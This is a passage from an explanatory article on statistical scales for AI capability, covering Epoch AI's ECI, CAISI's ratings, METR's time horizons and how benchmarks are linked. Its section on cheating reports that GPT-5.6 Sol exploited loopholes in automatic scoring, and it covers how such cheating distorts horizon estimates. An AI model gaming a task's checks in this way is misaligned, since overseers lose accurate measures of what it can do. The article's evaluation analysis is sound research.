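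Epoch AI's *FAQ* accepts that companies may publish only their best results, but argues that the independently run tests limit the effect. That seems right for recent models. The independent tests probably help less at the bottom of the scale, because nearly all of those 14 tests are older ones, such as HellaSwag, TriviaQA and WinoGrande, which suited the weakest models.

As with any joint fit, new results can also change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in the September table. This shift is well within the model's interval, but it is a good reason to compare scores only within the same edition of the index.

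Slopes also help estimate how long a benchmark will be useful. ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. Epoch AI calculates that a model has to gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI-1, and about 35 points on WeirdML. It estimates that the best models have been improving by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best models would go from 20% to 80% in under a year on ARC-AGI-1 and in two and a half years on WeirdML. A long-lasting test like WeirdML is valuable for linking generations of models, but distinguishing two similar models requires a steeper one.

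### A government scale built from single tasks

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) built a smaller scale to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The scale covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI applies the one-parameter model to results on individual tasks.

That model has no slope parameter, but CAISI doesn't need one to describe a benchmark that saturates slowly. Each task has its own difficulty, so a benchmark with a wide mix of difficulties gets a gentle curve, as in the example with difficulties 1 and 7. The one-parameter model can't represent a single task that separates strong models from weak ones unusually well or badly.

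CAISI deals with the weighting problem by giving each of five subject areas the same weight, and each benchmark within an area the same weight. This can weight individual benchmarks very unevenly. The report lists scores on nine benchmarks, including one on cybersecurity and three on mathematics. If those nine were the whole suite, the cybersecurity benchmark would carry 20% of the weight and each mathematics benchmark less than 7%.

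CAISI calls its scores "IRT-Estimated Elo", after chess ratings. A model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a given task. The table compares these scores with the ECI and a plain average of the nine listed benchmarks.

| Model | CAISI score (95% interval) | ECI (90% interval) | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | 86.6% |
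| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 149.3 (147.8–151.0) | 72.8% (eight benchmarks) |

Claude Opus 4.6 is 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any given task are about three times as high. If DeepSeek has a 10% chance of solving a task, Opus has a 25% chance. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek, so its odds are about 12 times as high, and it has a 58% chance of solving the same task.

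These ratios apply to a single task and can't be calculated directly from benchmark scores. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, an odds ratio of about 4.5. None of the benchmarks on which GPT-5.5 scored below 100% gives a ratio much above 5. Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which explains at least part of the difference between their ratios and the single-task ratios. In the earlier example, two units of capability multiplied the odds on every question by 7.4 but raised the score on the mixed benchmark only from 50% to 63%, which multiplied its odds by 1.7.

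The bottom two rows show the benefit of joint fitting. GPT-5.4 mini has a slightly higher plain average than DeepSeek V4 Pro only because technical problems left GPT-5.4 mini without a score on ARC-AGI-2, a hard benchmark on which DeepSeek scored 46%. On the eight benchmarks with scores for both models, DeepSeek averaged 75.4% and GPT-5.4 mini 72.8%. CAISI's fit accounts for the missing benchmark's difficulty and puts DeepSeek ahead, although the two intervals overlap.

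With two models, we could have fixed the plain average by using only the tests they share. That gets harder with every model we add. Among 264 models released since 2023, there may well be no benchmark with scores for all of them.

To save work, CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the tasks in its cybersecurity benchmark and used the fit to estimate the full score, 32%, from the difficulty of those tasks.

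CAISI controlled the software and the token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write on a task, so its scores are more comparable with each other. Epoch AI combines scores from many sources, which makes them less comparable but lets it cover seven times as many models. The models rank in the same order on both scales, except for those in the bottom two rows, which are too close to rank on either, but the spacing differs. The gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 is larger than the gap between DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 on CAISI's scale and clearly smaller on the ECI.

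### What "eight months behind" means

CAISI's main finding was that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by about eight months. This lag measures time, not a difference in capability. CAISI drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, then measured how much later the Chinese line reached the same level of capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier.

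The ECI result is nearly the same, which is useful because CAISI is a US government body comparing US and Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 149.2 in Epoch AI's table. GPT-5 was the first model to pass that score, eight and a half months earlier, in August 2025. The two indices share some benchmarks, so they aren't fully independent.

The figure is less precise than it sounds. At the bottom of its ECI interval, DeepSeek V4 Pro would match o3-pro, from June 2025, and be more than ten months behind. At the top, the first model above it would be Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and the lag would be about five months. Another reasonable method divides its 12.5-point gap to GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model of April 2026, by 14 points a year, which gives a lag of nearly eleven months.

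The lag also does not predict when DeepSeek will reach the level of GPT-5.5. DeepSeek would take eight months only if Chinese models now improve as fast as American ones did over the same stretch of the scale.

The choice of tests matters even more. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would put it only about two months behind. The eight-month figure is more believable because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, and two of them are not public, so DeepSeek is less likely to have trained on their questions.

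## Can human completion time serve as the scale of difficulty?

The ECI and CAISI's scale both use AI models' results to estimate how hard a test is. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead times skilled people on a task and uses that time as the task's difficulty. The premise, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, is that a task that takes a person an hour is harder than one that takes a minute. If that is also true for AI models, tasks from unrelated benchmarks can go on one scale, with a unit that everybody understands.

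Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point to the Lexile Framework as a precedent from school testing. It ties pupils' reading ability to an outside measure of text difficulty.

### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes people 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

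METR paid professionals to attempt most of these tasks and collected over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Seven research tasks are instead assigned a fixed time of eight hours, and a model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

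Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits the curve

P = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the task's human time, β is the slope and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is one half. This is the two-parameter IRT curve again, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, has one of about 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

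The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

Once we have h and β, we can calculate the horizon for any success rate. In a note on its statistical model, METR (2026) gives the formula for a success rate of p:

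horizon at p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. We can recover its whole curve of success rate against task length from these two numbers. The horizons differ by a factor of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. A success rate of 80% is 1.39 in log-odds and 50% is 0, so the model loses 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41, with each doubling of task length. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.92, which is a 71% chance.

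### What changes when difficulty comes from outside

In the small example with models A, B and C, model C's estimated capability depended on how two weaker models had done on the new benchmark. METR's method avoids this by fixing the human times in advance. The software can then fit each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change any other model's horizon. Two models could even take entirely different tasks and still be comparable, as long as the human times are right.

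The drawback is that the models' results can't correct an inaccurate human time. If METR rates a task at one hour and every model with a ten-hour horizon fails it, an IRT fit will assign the task a high difficulty, while METR's fit will keep the difficulty at one hour and lower those models' horizons.

Another difference is that the ECI fits a slope for each benchmark, while METR's method fits one for each model. In the ECI, a model with higher capability therefore has a higher expected score on every benchmark. In METR's method, longer tasks are harder for every model, but two models' curves can cross, so one model can be better on short tasks and the other on long ones.

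GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are an example. GPT-5's horizons on the original suite, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists, were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. That gives it a steeper slope, 0.56 per doubling, and these predicted success rates:

| Human time | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 39% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 17% | 33% |

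The curves cross at about 21 minutes. So Opus 4.5's horizon is more than twice as long as GPT-5's at 50% success but only two minutes longer at 80%. At 90%, GPT-5's horizon is longer, at 9 minutes compared with 7. Other models have also changed order between 50% and 80%, METR's two usual success rates. Before GPT-5 came out, Grok 4 had the longest horizon at 50%, at 110 minutes compared with 92 for o3, but tdo notes that o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record at 80%, at 20 minutes.

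Opus 4.5 is unlikely to be really worse than an older model at four-minute tasks. Some of the difference probably comes from fitting one straight line, in log-odds, to tasks that range from seconds to days. A commenter in the forum thread *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* pointed out that if Claude had succeeded at the 15-second tasks, its 50% horizon might have been shorter. Failures on very short tasks flatten the line, and a flatter line can reach 50% at a longer task length. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a model can also raise its horizon considerably by getting a few of the tasks of eight hours or more right, through luck or overfitting, and gives Opus 4.5 as an example.

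Nguyen and Fithian tested whether giving each model its own slope improves predictions. They fitted curves for 26 models to some of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite, then predicted success on the rest. Giving all the models the same slope improved the predictions on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. Curves with the same slope never cross, so the models' order would be the same at every success rate. The result is a good reason not to read much into a crossing between two similar models' curves, though it doesn't prove that the true slopes are equal.

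### How well does human time predict success?

Kwa and colleagues found that, across the whole task suite, the logarithm of human completion time explains about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. But the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a ratio of about 100,000 to 1, and even a crude measure of difficulty should predict success well over such a wide range.

Human time predicts difficulty much less well over part of that range. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from both the models' results and its human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose, so a 20-minute task was on average not much harder for models than a 3-minute one. Below and above that stretch, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time. The flat stretch mainly affects GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. When they allowed for it, some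 of those models' horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ a lot in how difficult they are for a model. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore means, to a large extent, that the model can do some tasks of that length and not others, rather than that it has a 50% chance of succeeding at each one.

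This variation helps explain why the 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% one. If Opus 4.5 had a fixed chance of failing for each minute of human work a task requires, a pattern considered in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), its success rate would halve with each additional 289 minutes and its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon was 27 minutes. When a suite contains some short tasks that a model can't do and some long ones that it can, success falls more gradually with length, and the 80% horizon is much shorter.

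Even so, human time puts the models in nearly the same places as a more conventional IRT scale. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's horizons with the capability estimates from their own IRT model, which lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. After rescaling, the two agreed with an R² of 0.996, though the comparison isn't fully independent because their model also uses the human times. For software tasks, then, human time mainly adds a meaningful unit.

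Human completion time may predict AI success unusually well in software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR research that found a low correlation between the two in video understanding, and work by Mertens and co-authors that found human time a weak predictor across many kinds of paid work. For many tasks, the premise clearly fails. Models still fail some simple spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, and they can quickly do some jobs that would take a person an extremely long time.

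### Whose time, and who measured it?

Many of the human times are estimates. Kwa and colleagues had no timed attempts for 21 of their tasks and relied on researchers' judgement. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts set the times for 29% of the tasks in the current suite, because METR had no valid measurement for them. Long tasks are the worst affected. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, according to the suite's release notes (METR, 2026). Recent models have horizons that are hours long, so the part of the scale that matters most for them is mainly expert guesswork.

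The source of the human completion times could affect the measured rate of progress. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. When Kwa and colleagues used these estimates, models' time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own task suite. They found that the estimates were shorter than the times their paid contractors needed, especially on the easiest tasks. Such underestimates would make weak models look weaker and progress look faster.

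Completion time also depends on how well the person being timed knows the work. METR's contractors are skilled, with about five years of experience on average, but they have little background in each task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, Opus 4.5's 289 minutes would correspond to 16 to 58 minutes of work by someone who already knew the code. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

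Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed are a small, biased sample of its peers. This is a serious problem for reading a horizon as the hours a typical engineer would need, but less serious for comparing models. If the sample were twice as fast as typical engineers on every task, METR's horizons would all be half as long as they should be, but the ratios between models wouldn't change. The ratios would be wrong only if the bias varied with task length, which is possible because timed attempts are common for short tasks and rare for long ones.

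Failed human attempts don't affect the completion times. On the two suites that contain the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%), and METR used the times of those 286. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR usually reports models' horizons at a fixed success rate and doesn't compare them with how often people succeed. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar. That is true for software that a company has to rely on, but paid professionals succeeded only slightly more often than that on these tasks under these conditions.

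Critics and METR largely agree about the tasks. Witkin calls them contrived, and the differences from real work that he lists come from METR's own paper. A computer program scores every solution, no task involves other people or AI agents, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of real work that make a task "messier". They found that, among tasks that took people the same time, models did worse on the messier ones. So messiness makes a task harder for models in a way that human completion time doesn't measure.

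### Running out of long tasks

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and harder ones that it usually fails. The current suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, twice as many as the original, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer.

A rough calculation shows how little these tasks help to distinguish strong models. If two models had Opus 4.5's slope and horizons of 16 and 32 hours, their chances of success on a 24-hour task would be 44% and 54%. We'd expect the stronger model to pass about half a task more across the five longest tasks. If we add the 26 tasks between 8 and 16 hours, the expected difference is about three tasks out of 31. Chance differences in which tasks were included in the suite would change either model's total by nearly as much.

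The published intervals are correspondingly wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left that could show what it couldn't do. In March 2026, METR also found that a mistake in its fitting method had raised its horizon estimates, more for recent models than for earlier ones. A METR progress report (2026) described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

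When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that. Marcus replies that the suite can still measure much stronger models if we require 80% or 95% success. He is right about 80%, because models reach that rate on much shorter tasks, and METR has more of those. Horizons at very high success rates are harder to measure. METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

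The other solution is to write longer tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

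Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but using them assumes that difficulty keeps rising with the logarithm of human time, and Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that this might not hold beyond the present range. If difficulty levels off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little gain in capability. The open-ended tasks raise a further doubt because they depend on judgement, and the time a person spends on a task is a poor guide to how much judgement it takes.

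### What if the model cheats?

Automatic scoring also means that a model can sometimes pass a task without doing the work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes this cheating as breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes. METR searches for such attempts with language models and keywords, then has several people check the suspicious ones. It normally counts cheating as failure.

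That rule became decisive with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In its post on the evaluation, which OpenAI had to approve before publication, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. R&D World gives the results under three different rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
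| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. Newsroom America attributes a pace of one doubling every four months to METR's original plot. At that pace, the gap is about a year and a half of progress.

Each of the three rules can bias the estimate. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success gives credit for finding a flaw in the scoring program, which may take skill but isn't the skill that the human time measures. Leaving the attempts out avoids bias only if the model is as likely to cheat on tasks it can do as on tasks it can't. It also removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which were the ones METR most needed. The resulting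 interval goes up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, on a suite whose longest tasks take about 30 hours.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Under its usual rule, Sol ranks at about the level of Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview, but that order depends on assuming that the model couldn't do any task on which it was caught taking a shortcut.

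## What links the weakest models to the strongest?

METR uses human times to fix the difficulty of every task in advance. The ECI and CAISI's scale don't have such times, so they have to compare a very weak model with a very strong one through the models and benchmarks in between. This is chain linking, which Briggs did by hand when he added up three shifts to put his sixth-graders on the third-graders' scale. A joint fit does this addition automatically, but it still gets most of its information about the distance between the weakest and strongest models from the models and benchmarks in the middle.

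### A chain with one middle model

Suppose an old model took test X, a new model took test Y, and only a middle model took both:

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | no score |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | no score | 50% |

In log-odds, 50% is 0, 88% is 1.99 and 12% is −1.99. If both tests have a slope of 1, the middle model is 1.99 units above the old one and the new model is 1.99 units above the middle one. The new model is then about 4.0 units above the old one, so its odds of answering a typical question on X correctly are more than 50 times the old model's.

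But if Y has a slope of 2, two units of log-odds on Y correspond to only one unit of capability. The gap is then about 3.0, and the odds differ by a factor of 20. Both versions fit all four scores perfectly, so we can't tell which is right from one middle model.

A second middle model would help. If it scored 95% on X, we'd expect it to score 26% on Y with a slope of 1 and 48% with a slope of 2. But the 95% is imprecise. On a test of 100 questions, such a model could easily score 92% or 98%, which are 1.4 units apart in log-odds.

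Sampling error makes the gap uncertain even if we know both slopes. The standard error of a score's log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of questions and p is the score. With 100 questions, that is 0.20 at a score of 50% and 0.31 at 88% or 12%. The errors in the four scores combine to √(0.20² + 0.31² + 0.31² + 0.20²), or 0.52, so the 95% interval around the gap of 4.0 is about ±1.0.

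Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimated the slope between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using the six models in his audit with scores on both. In log-odds, the slope was 0.98, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.16. Six models are enough to reliably detect a difference from 1 only if it is about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 models, assuming they were as noisy and as spread out as these six. The estimate also depends on the choice of curve, and the slope was 1.31 when he used plain percentages.

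Costa ran the same check on METR's original and enlarged task suites, using seven models with horizons on both. On average, models that were one doubling apart on the original suite were about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one (interval 1.02 to 1.39). If the human times were accurate, the two suites should have agreed. Seven models are modest evidence, but the result suggests that even a scale with an outside measure of difficulty needs to be checked with shared models.

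### Overlap in the Rosetta Stone data

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, an average of about seven per model and 35 per benchmark. If those scores were spread at random, any two benchmarks would share about seven models. The real overlap is probably less even, because developers mostly report results on the benchmarks in use at the time.

An appendix to the paper has an overlap matrix, which counts the models shared by each pair of benchmarks, with the benchmarks ordered by release date. The oldest and newest benchmarks can be linked even if they share no models, because the chain between them is made of pairs of benchmarks of similar difficulty. It breaks only if benchmarks somewhere in the middle have too few models in common.

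Leaving out models with three or fewer scores helps keep these links strong. When Ho and colleagues varied that cutoff, most estimates stayed about the same, but requiring fewer scores gave more models implausibly high or low capability estimates.

Data from before 2023 are much sparser, with about 100 scores from a handful of models, so the main analysis omits them. In that analysis, the best models improve by an estimated 0.55 units a year (interval 0.45 to 0.67). Including the early data lowers the estimate to 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46).

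Recent models' scores barely changed between the two fits. GPT-5 went from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4 from 1.60 to 1.62. The lower rate therefore comes almost entirely from the early models' scores. GPT-3 scored 1.01, only 0.6 units below GPT-4, while GPT-5 scored 1.0 unit above GPT-4. Many users had felt that the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger, and Ho and colleagues suggest that sparse early data may be one reason for the disagreement.

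Thin links could cause an error like this, but early progress may also have been slower. Within the better-linked data, the researchers found a rate of 0.35 units a year before spring 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Including more early years would therefore lower the average even if every link were perfect. The narrower interval around 0.42 doesn't show which explanation is right. Fitting a line to a longer period usually gives a more precise slope, but that precision assumes the early models' positions were estimated correctly.

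### One benchmark for Kimi K3

New models can be badly linked too. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way the model was hosted limited which tests they ran. Its overall cyber score comes from one benchmark, ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks involve turning flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Every other model's score draws on more tasks and more kinds of cyber skill.

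The agencies gave Kimi K3 a wider interval because of this. But an interval based on the number of tasks doesn't cover the possibility that the model is unusually good or bad at this particular skill. On the agencies' scale, 400 points are a factor of 10 in the odds of solving a task. If Kimi K3's odds on ExploitBench are half what its general cyber ability would suggest, its overall score is 120 points too low. If five equally weighted benchmarks made up the link, the same weakness on one of them would lower the score by only about 24 points.

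Some independent evidence supports the order of the models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in this area in June 2026, reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. ExploitBench also puts Kimi K3 between GLM-5.2 and the best American models, so the ranking looks fairly safe, but the distances between the models on the overall scale are much less certain.

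### Changing the reference benchmark doesn't test the links

The Rosetta Stone paper uses the word "anchor" for its reference benchmark, WinoGrande. Setting the zero and unit is a different job from that of the anchors in chain linking, which connect one part of the scale to another. (WinoGrande does both, because it also has scores from many models.)

Ho and colleagues tried other reference benchmarks and found that the estimates changed very little. This sounds like good evidence for the scale, but the zero and unit are arbitrary, so it could hardly have come out otherwise. If the new reference benchmark has difficulty D and slope α on the old scale, every capability C becomes

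C′ = α(C − D).

If D is 2 and α is 3, GPT-4 moves from 1.60 to −1.20, o3 from 2.51 to 1.53, and GPT-5 from 2.65 to 1.95. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 triples from 1.05 to 3.15, and the gap between o3 and GPT-5 triples from 0.14 to 0.42, so the second gap is 13% of the first on either scale. A pure least-squares fit gives exactly the same result once we convert back to the old units.

The small changes the researchers found must have another source, most likely the L2 penalty. The penalty depends on the size of the numbers, so its effect changes with the units. The test shows that the penalty does little harm, but it can't reveal a bad link. If we made Y the reference benchmark instead of X in the worked example, we still wouldn't know whether the second step is as long as the first or half as long.

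A better test is to remove some of the links and fit the scale again. Ho and colleagues did this 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, and 95% of the resulting trends were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year.

### Which questions should carry the link?

Anchors aren't interchangeable, although random removal treats them as if they were. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* found larger gains with upper-grade questions as anchors than with lower-grade ones, and a mixture gave gains in between. The results came from the i-Ready Diagnostic, a mathematics test by Curriculum Associates.

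For example, suppose 70% of third-graders and 78% of fourth-graders can answer a question from the grade 3 curriculum. If we treat all the pupils in a grade as equally able, that is a gap of 0.42 units. On a question from the grade 4 curriculum, which only the older pupils have studied, the scores might be 20% and 45%, a gap of 1.19 units. Briggs calls the first kind of question a down-link and the second an up-link. The Rasch model requires both to give the same gap, apart from sampling error. When they don't, the measured growth depends on the choice of questions.

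The i-Ready study also checked whether the shared questions kept the same difficulty in both grades and whether their order of difficulty changed. The upper-grade questions appeared more vulnerable to these problems, so the largest gains came from the less trustworthy anchors. The lower-grade result could also be wrong, because those questions cover little of what the older pupils were taught and may miss real learning.

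The AI equivalent of an upper-grade question is a benchmark for a skill that developers began to train between two generations of models, such as operating software tools. Only the later generation was trained in that skill, so linking the generations through that benchmark will make the gap between them look large. Linking them through an older test of general knowledge will probably make the gap look smaller, although leaked questions can widen it by raising later models' scores on old benchmarks. Epoch AI could repeat the i-Ready experiment with its own data by linking 2023 models to 2025 models through only the older benchmarks they share, and then through only the newer ones.

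Anchors can also fail because they are far too easy or too hard for one group. Pibal and Cesnik (2011), in *Evaluating the Quantity-Quality Trade-off in the Selection of Anchor Items*, tried to place an English reading test for younger Austrian pupils on the scale of a grade 8 test, using five shared questions. For the younger pupils, the easiest question was 0.94 units harder than its grade 8 value, and the hardest was 0.79 units easier. Both were about two units or more from the average younger pupil's level. Pibal and Cesnik argued that a few good anchors can be better than many bad ones, so they dropped these two questions and kept the other three.

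This is one small study, and dropping anchors after seeing the results is risky, because a question that doesn't fit may be evidence that the two groups differ. But the warning about distance seems sound. Pibal and Cesnik cite a school rule that a question should not be used more than one year away from its intended grade. Epoch AI's requirement of at least four scores between 10% and 90% serves a similar purpose for models.

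### Running old models again

Researchers can add links that were missing when an AI model came out. Anyone who has kept the model's weights (the file of numbers that defines it) can run it unchanged on a test written years later. Schools can't retest the third-graders of 2019 in the same way, because those children are now teenagers.

In the worked example, running more middle models on both tests would be more useful than running the old model on test Y and comparing it directly with the new one. More middle models would reduce the sampling error and help to determine Y's slope. With slopes of 1, we'd expect the old model to get about two of Y's 100 questions right. A score that low is so imprecise that the direct comparison would have an interval of about ±1.5, compared with ±1.0 from the chain.

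Re-running has several practical limits:

- **Withdrawn models.** If a company offers a model only through its own servers and then switches it off, outsiders can't test it again. In the sample of 62 models that Costa audited, 26 have a METR time horizon and every one of them is closed. None of the 35 models with downloadable weights has one. So in this sample, the models behind METR's trend are the ones that outsiders could lose.
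- **Changed harnesses.** The weights stay fixed, but the software around them doesn't, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much that can matter. Re-running everything with one harness removes this difference between models, but an old model may then fail because it can't follow the harness's format.
- **Short context windows.** The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Many early models can't fit a long document or a large software project into theirs, so they score zero without attempting the actual problem.
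- **Cost.** Each attempt at the simulated network attack that UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text), and they made ten attempts.

Testing a model on an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark takes less work if each question is chosen according to how the model has done so far, because it then answers few questions that are far too easy or too hard for it. When Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this on HellaSwag in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, 41 questions gave capability estimates that differed on average by 0.157 units from those based on 5,600 questions. The models' capabilities ranged from about −3 to 3, so the estimates are accurate enough to place an old model on the scale, but not to separate two similar models.

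### Building the links on purpose

Most links between AI benchmarks exist because someone happened to run the same model on both. A testing company would plan these links in advance, and a few researchers have started to do this for AI.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose a designed anchor set as part of a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. They built separate scales for four behaviours, including following precise instructions and refusing harmful requests. For each scale:

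1. A fixed panel of nine models attempts every candidate question 40 times.
2. The researchers keep a question if at least one panel model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time.
3. They estimate the difficulties with the Rasch model and hold them fixed.
4. A new model answers questions from this set, and the software estimates only its capability.
5. If the new model is outside the panel's range, a search program writes questions that it passes about half the time. The panel then attempts those questions too, which puts them on the existing scale.

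As with any fixed anchors, old scores don't change. The method is weakest at its last step. If a new model is four units above the best panel model, the best panel model passes less than 2% of the time on a question that the new model passes half the time. The panel's results then provide almost no information about how hard the question is. To maintain such a scale for years, its owners would have to add stronger models to the panel before the gap gets that wide.

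Li and colleagues used data from a public leaderboard showing how more than 3,000 models answered every question. Fitting all the questions at once would have taken too much computing, so they divided them into sets of at least 100 and fitted each set separately. Because the same models had answered every set, the researchers could then put the results on one scale. This is common-model linking with thousands of anchor models, whereas the worked example has one. The study covers only five fairly old benchmarks, and the method needs the answers to individual questions.

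*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish those answers by default. One of its charts illustrates the problem with averages by plotting the MMLU scores of 66 models from before November 2023 and the MMLU-Pro scores of 72 models from after June 2024. The newer models score higher even though MMLU-Pro is the harder test. But the two groups have no models in common, so the chart can't show how much better the newer models are, or how much of the difference comes from leaked questions.

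Question-level data would improve the links in two ways. Analysts could find the questions that are the right difficulty to connect two generations, since even a benchmark on which the generations average 85% and 97% may contain a few dozen. They could also check each shared question for drift, as Pibal and Cesnik did. An average would not show that a question had become easier for one generation and harder for another.

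The main objection is that publishing more about a benchmark makes it easier for its questions to leak into training data. This seems manageable for linking, because the fit requires only a label for each question and a record of which models got it right. The questions' text can stay private, although analysts would then find it harder to work out why a question had drifted.

The paper's team has started OpenEval, an archive of over 10.7 million answers from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions. Coverage is uneven, ranging from 11 to 252 models per dataset. The low end, 11, is less than half of what Costa estimated he'd need to detect a 10% difference in slope between MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

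## What do scores near zero or near chance tell us?

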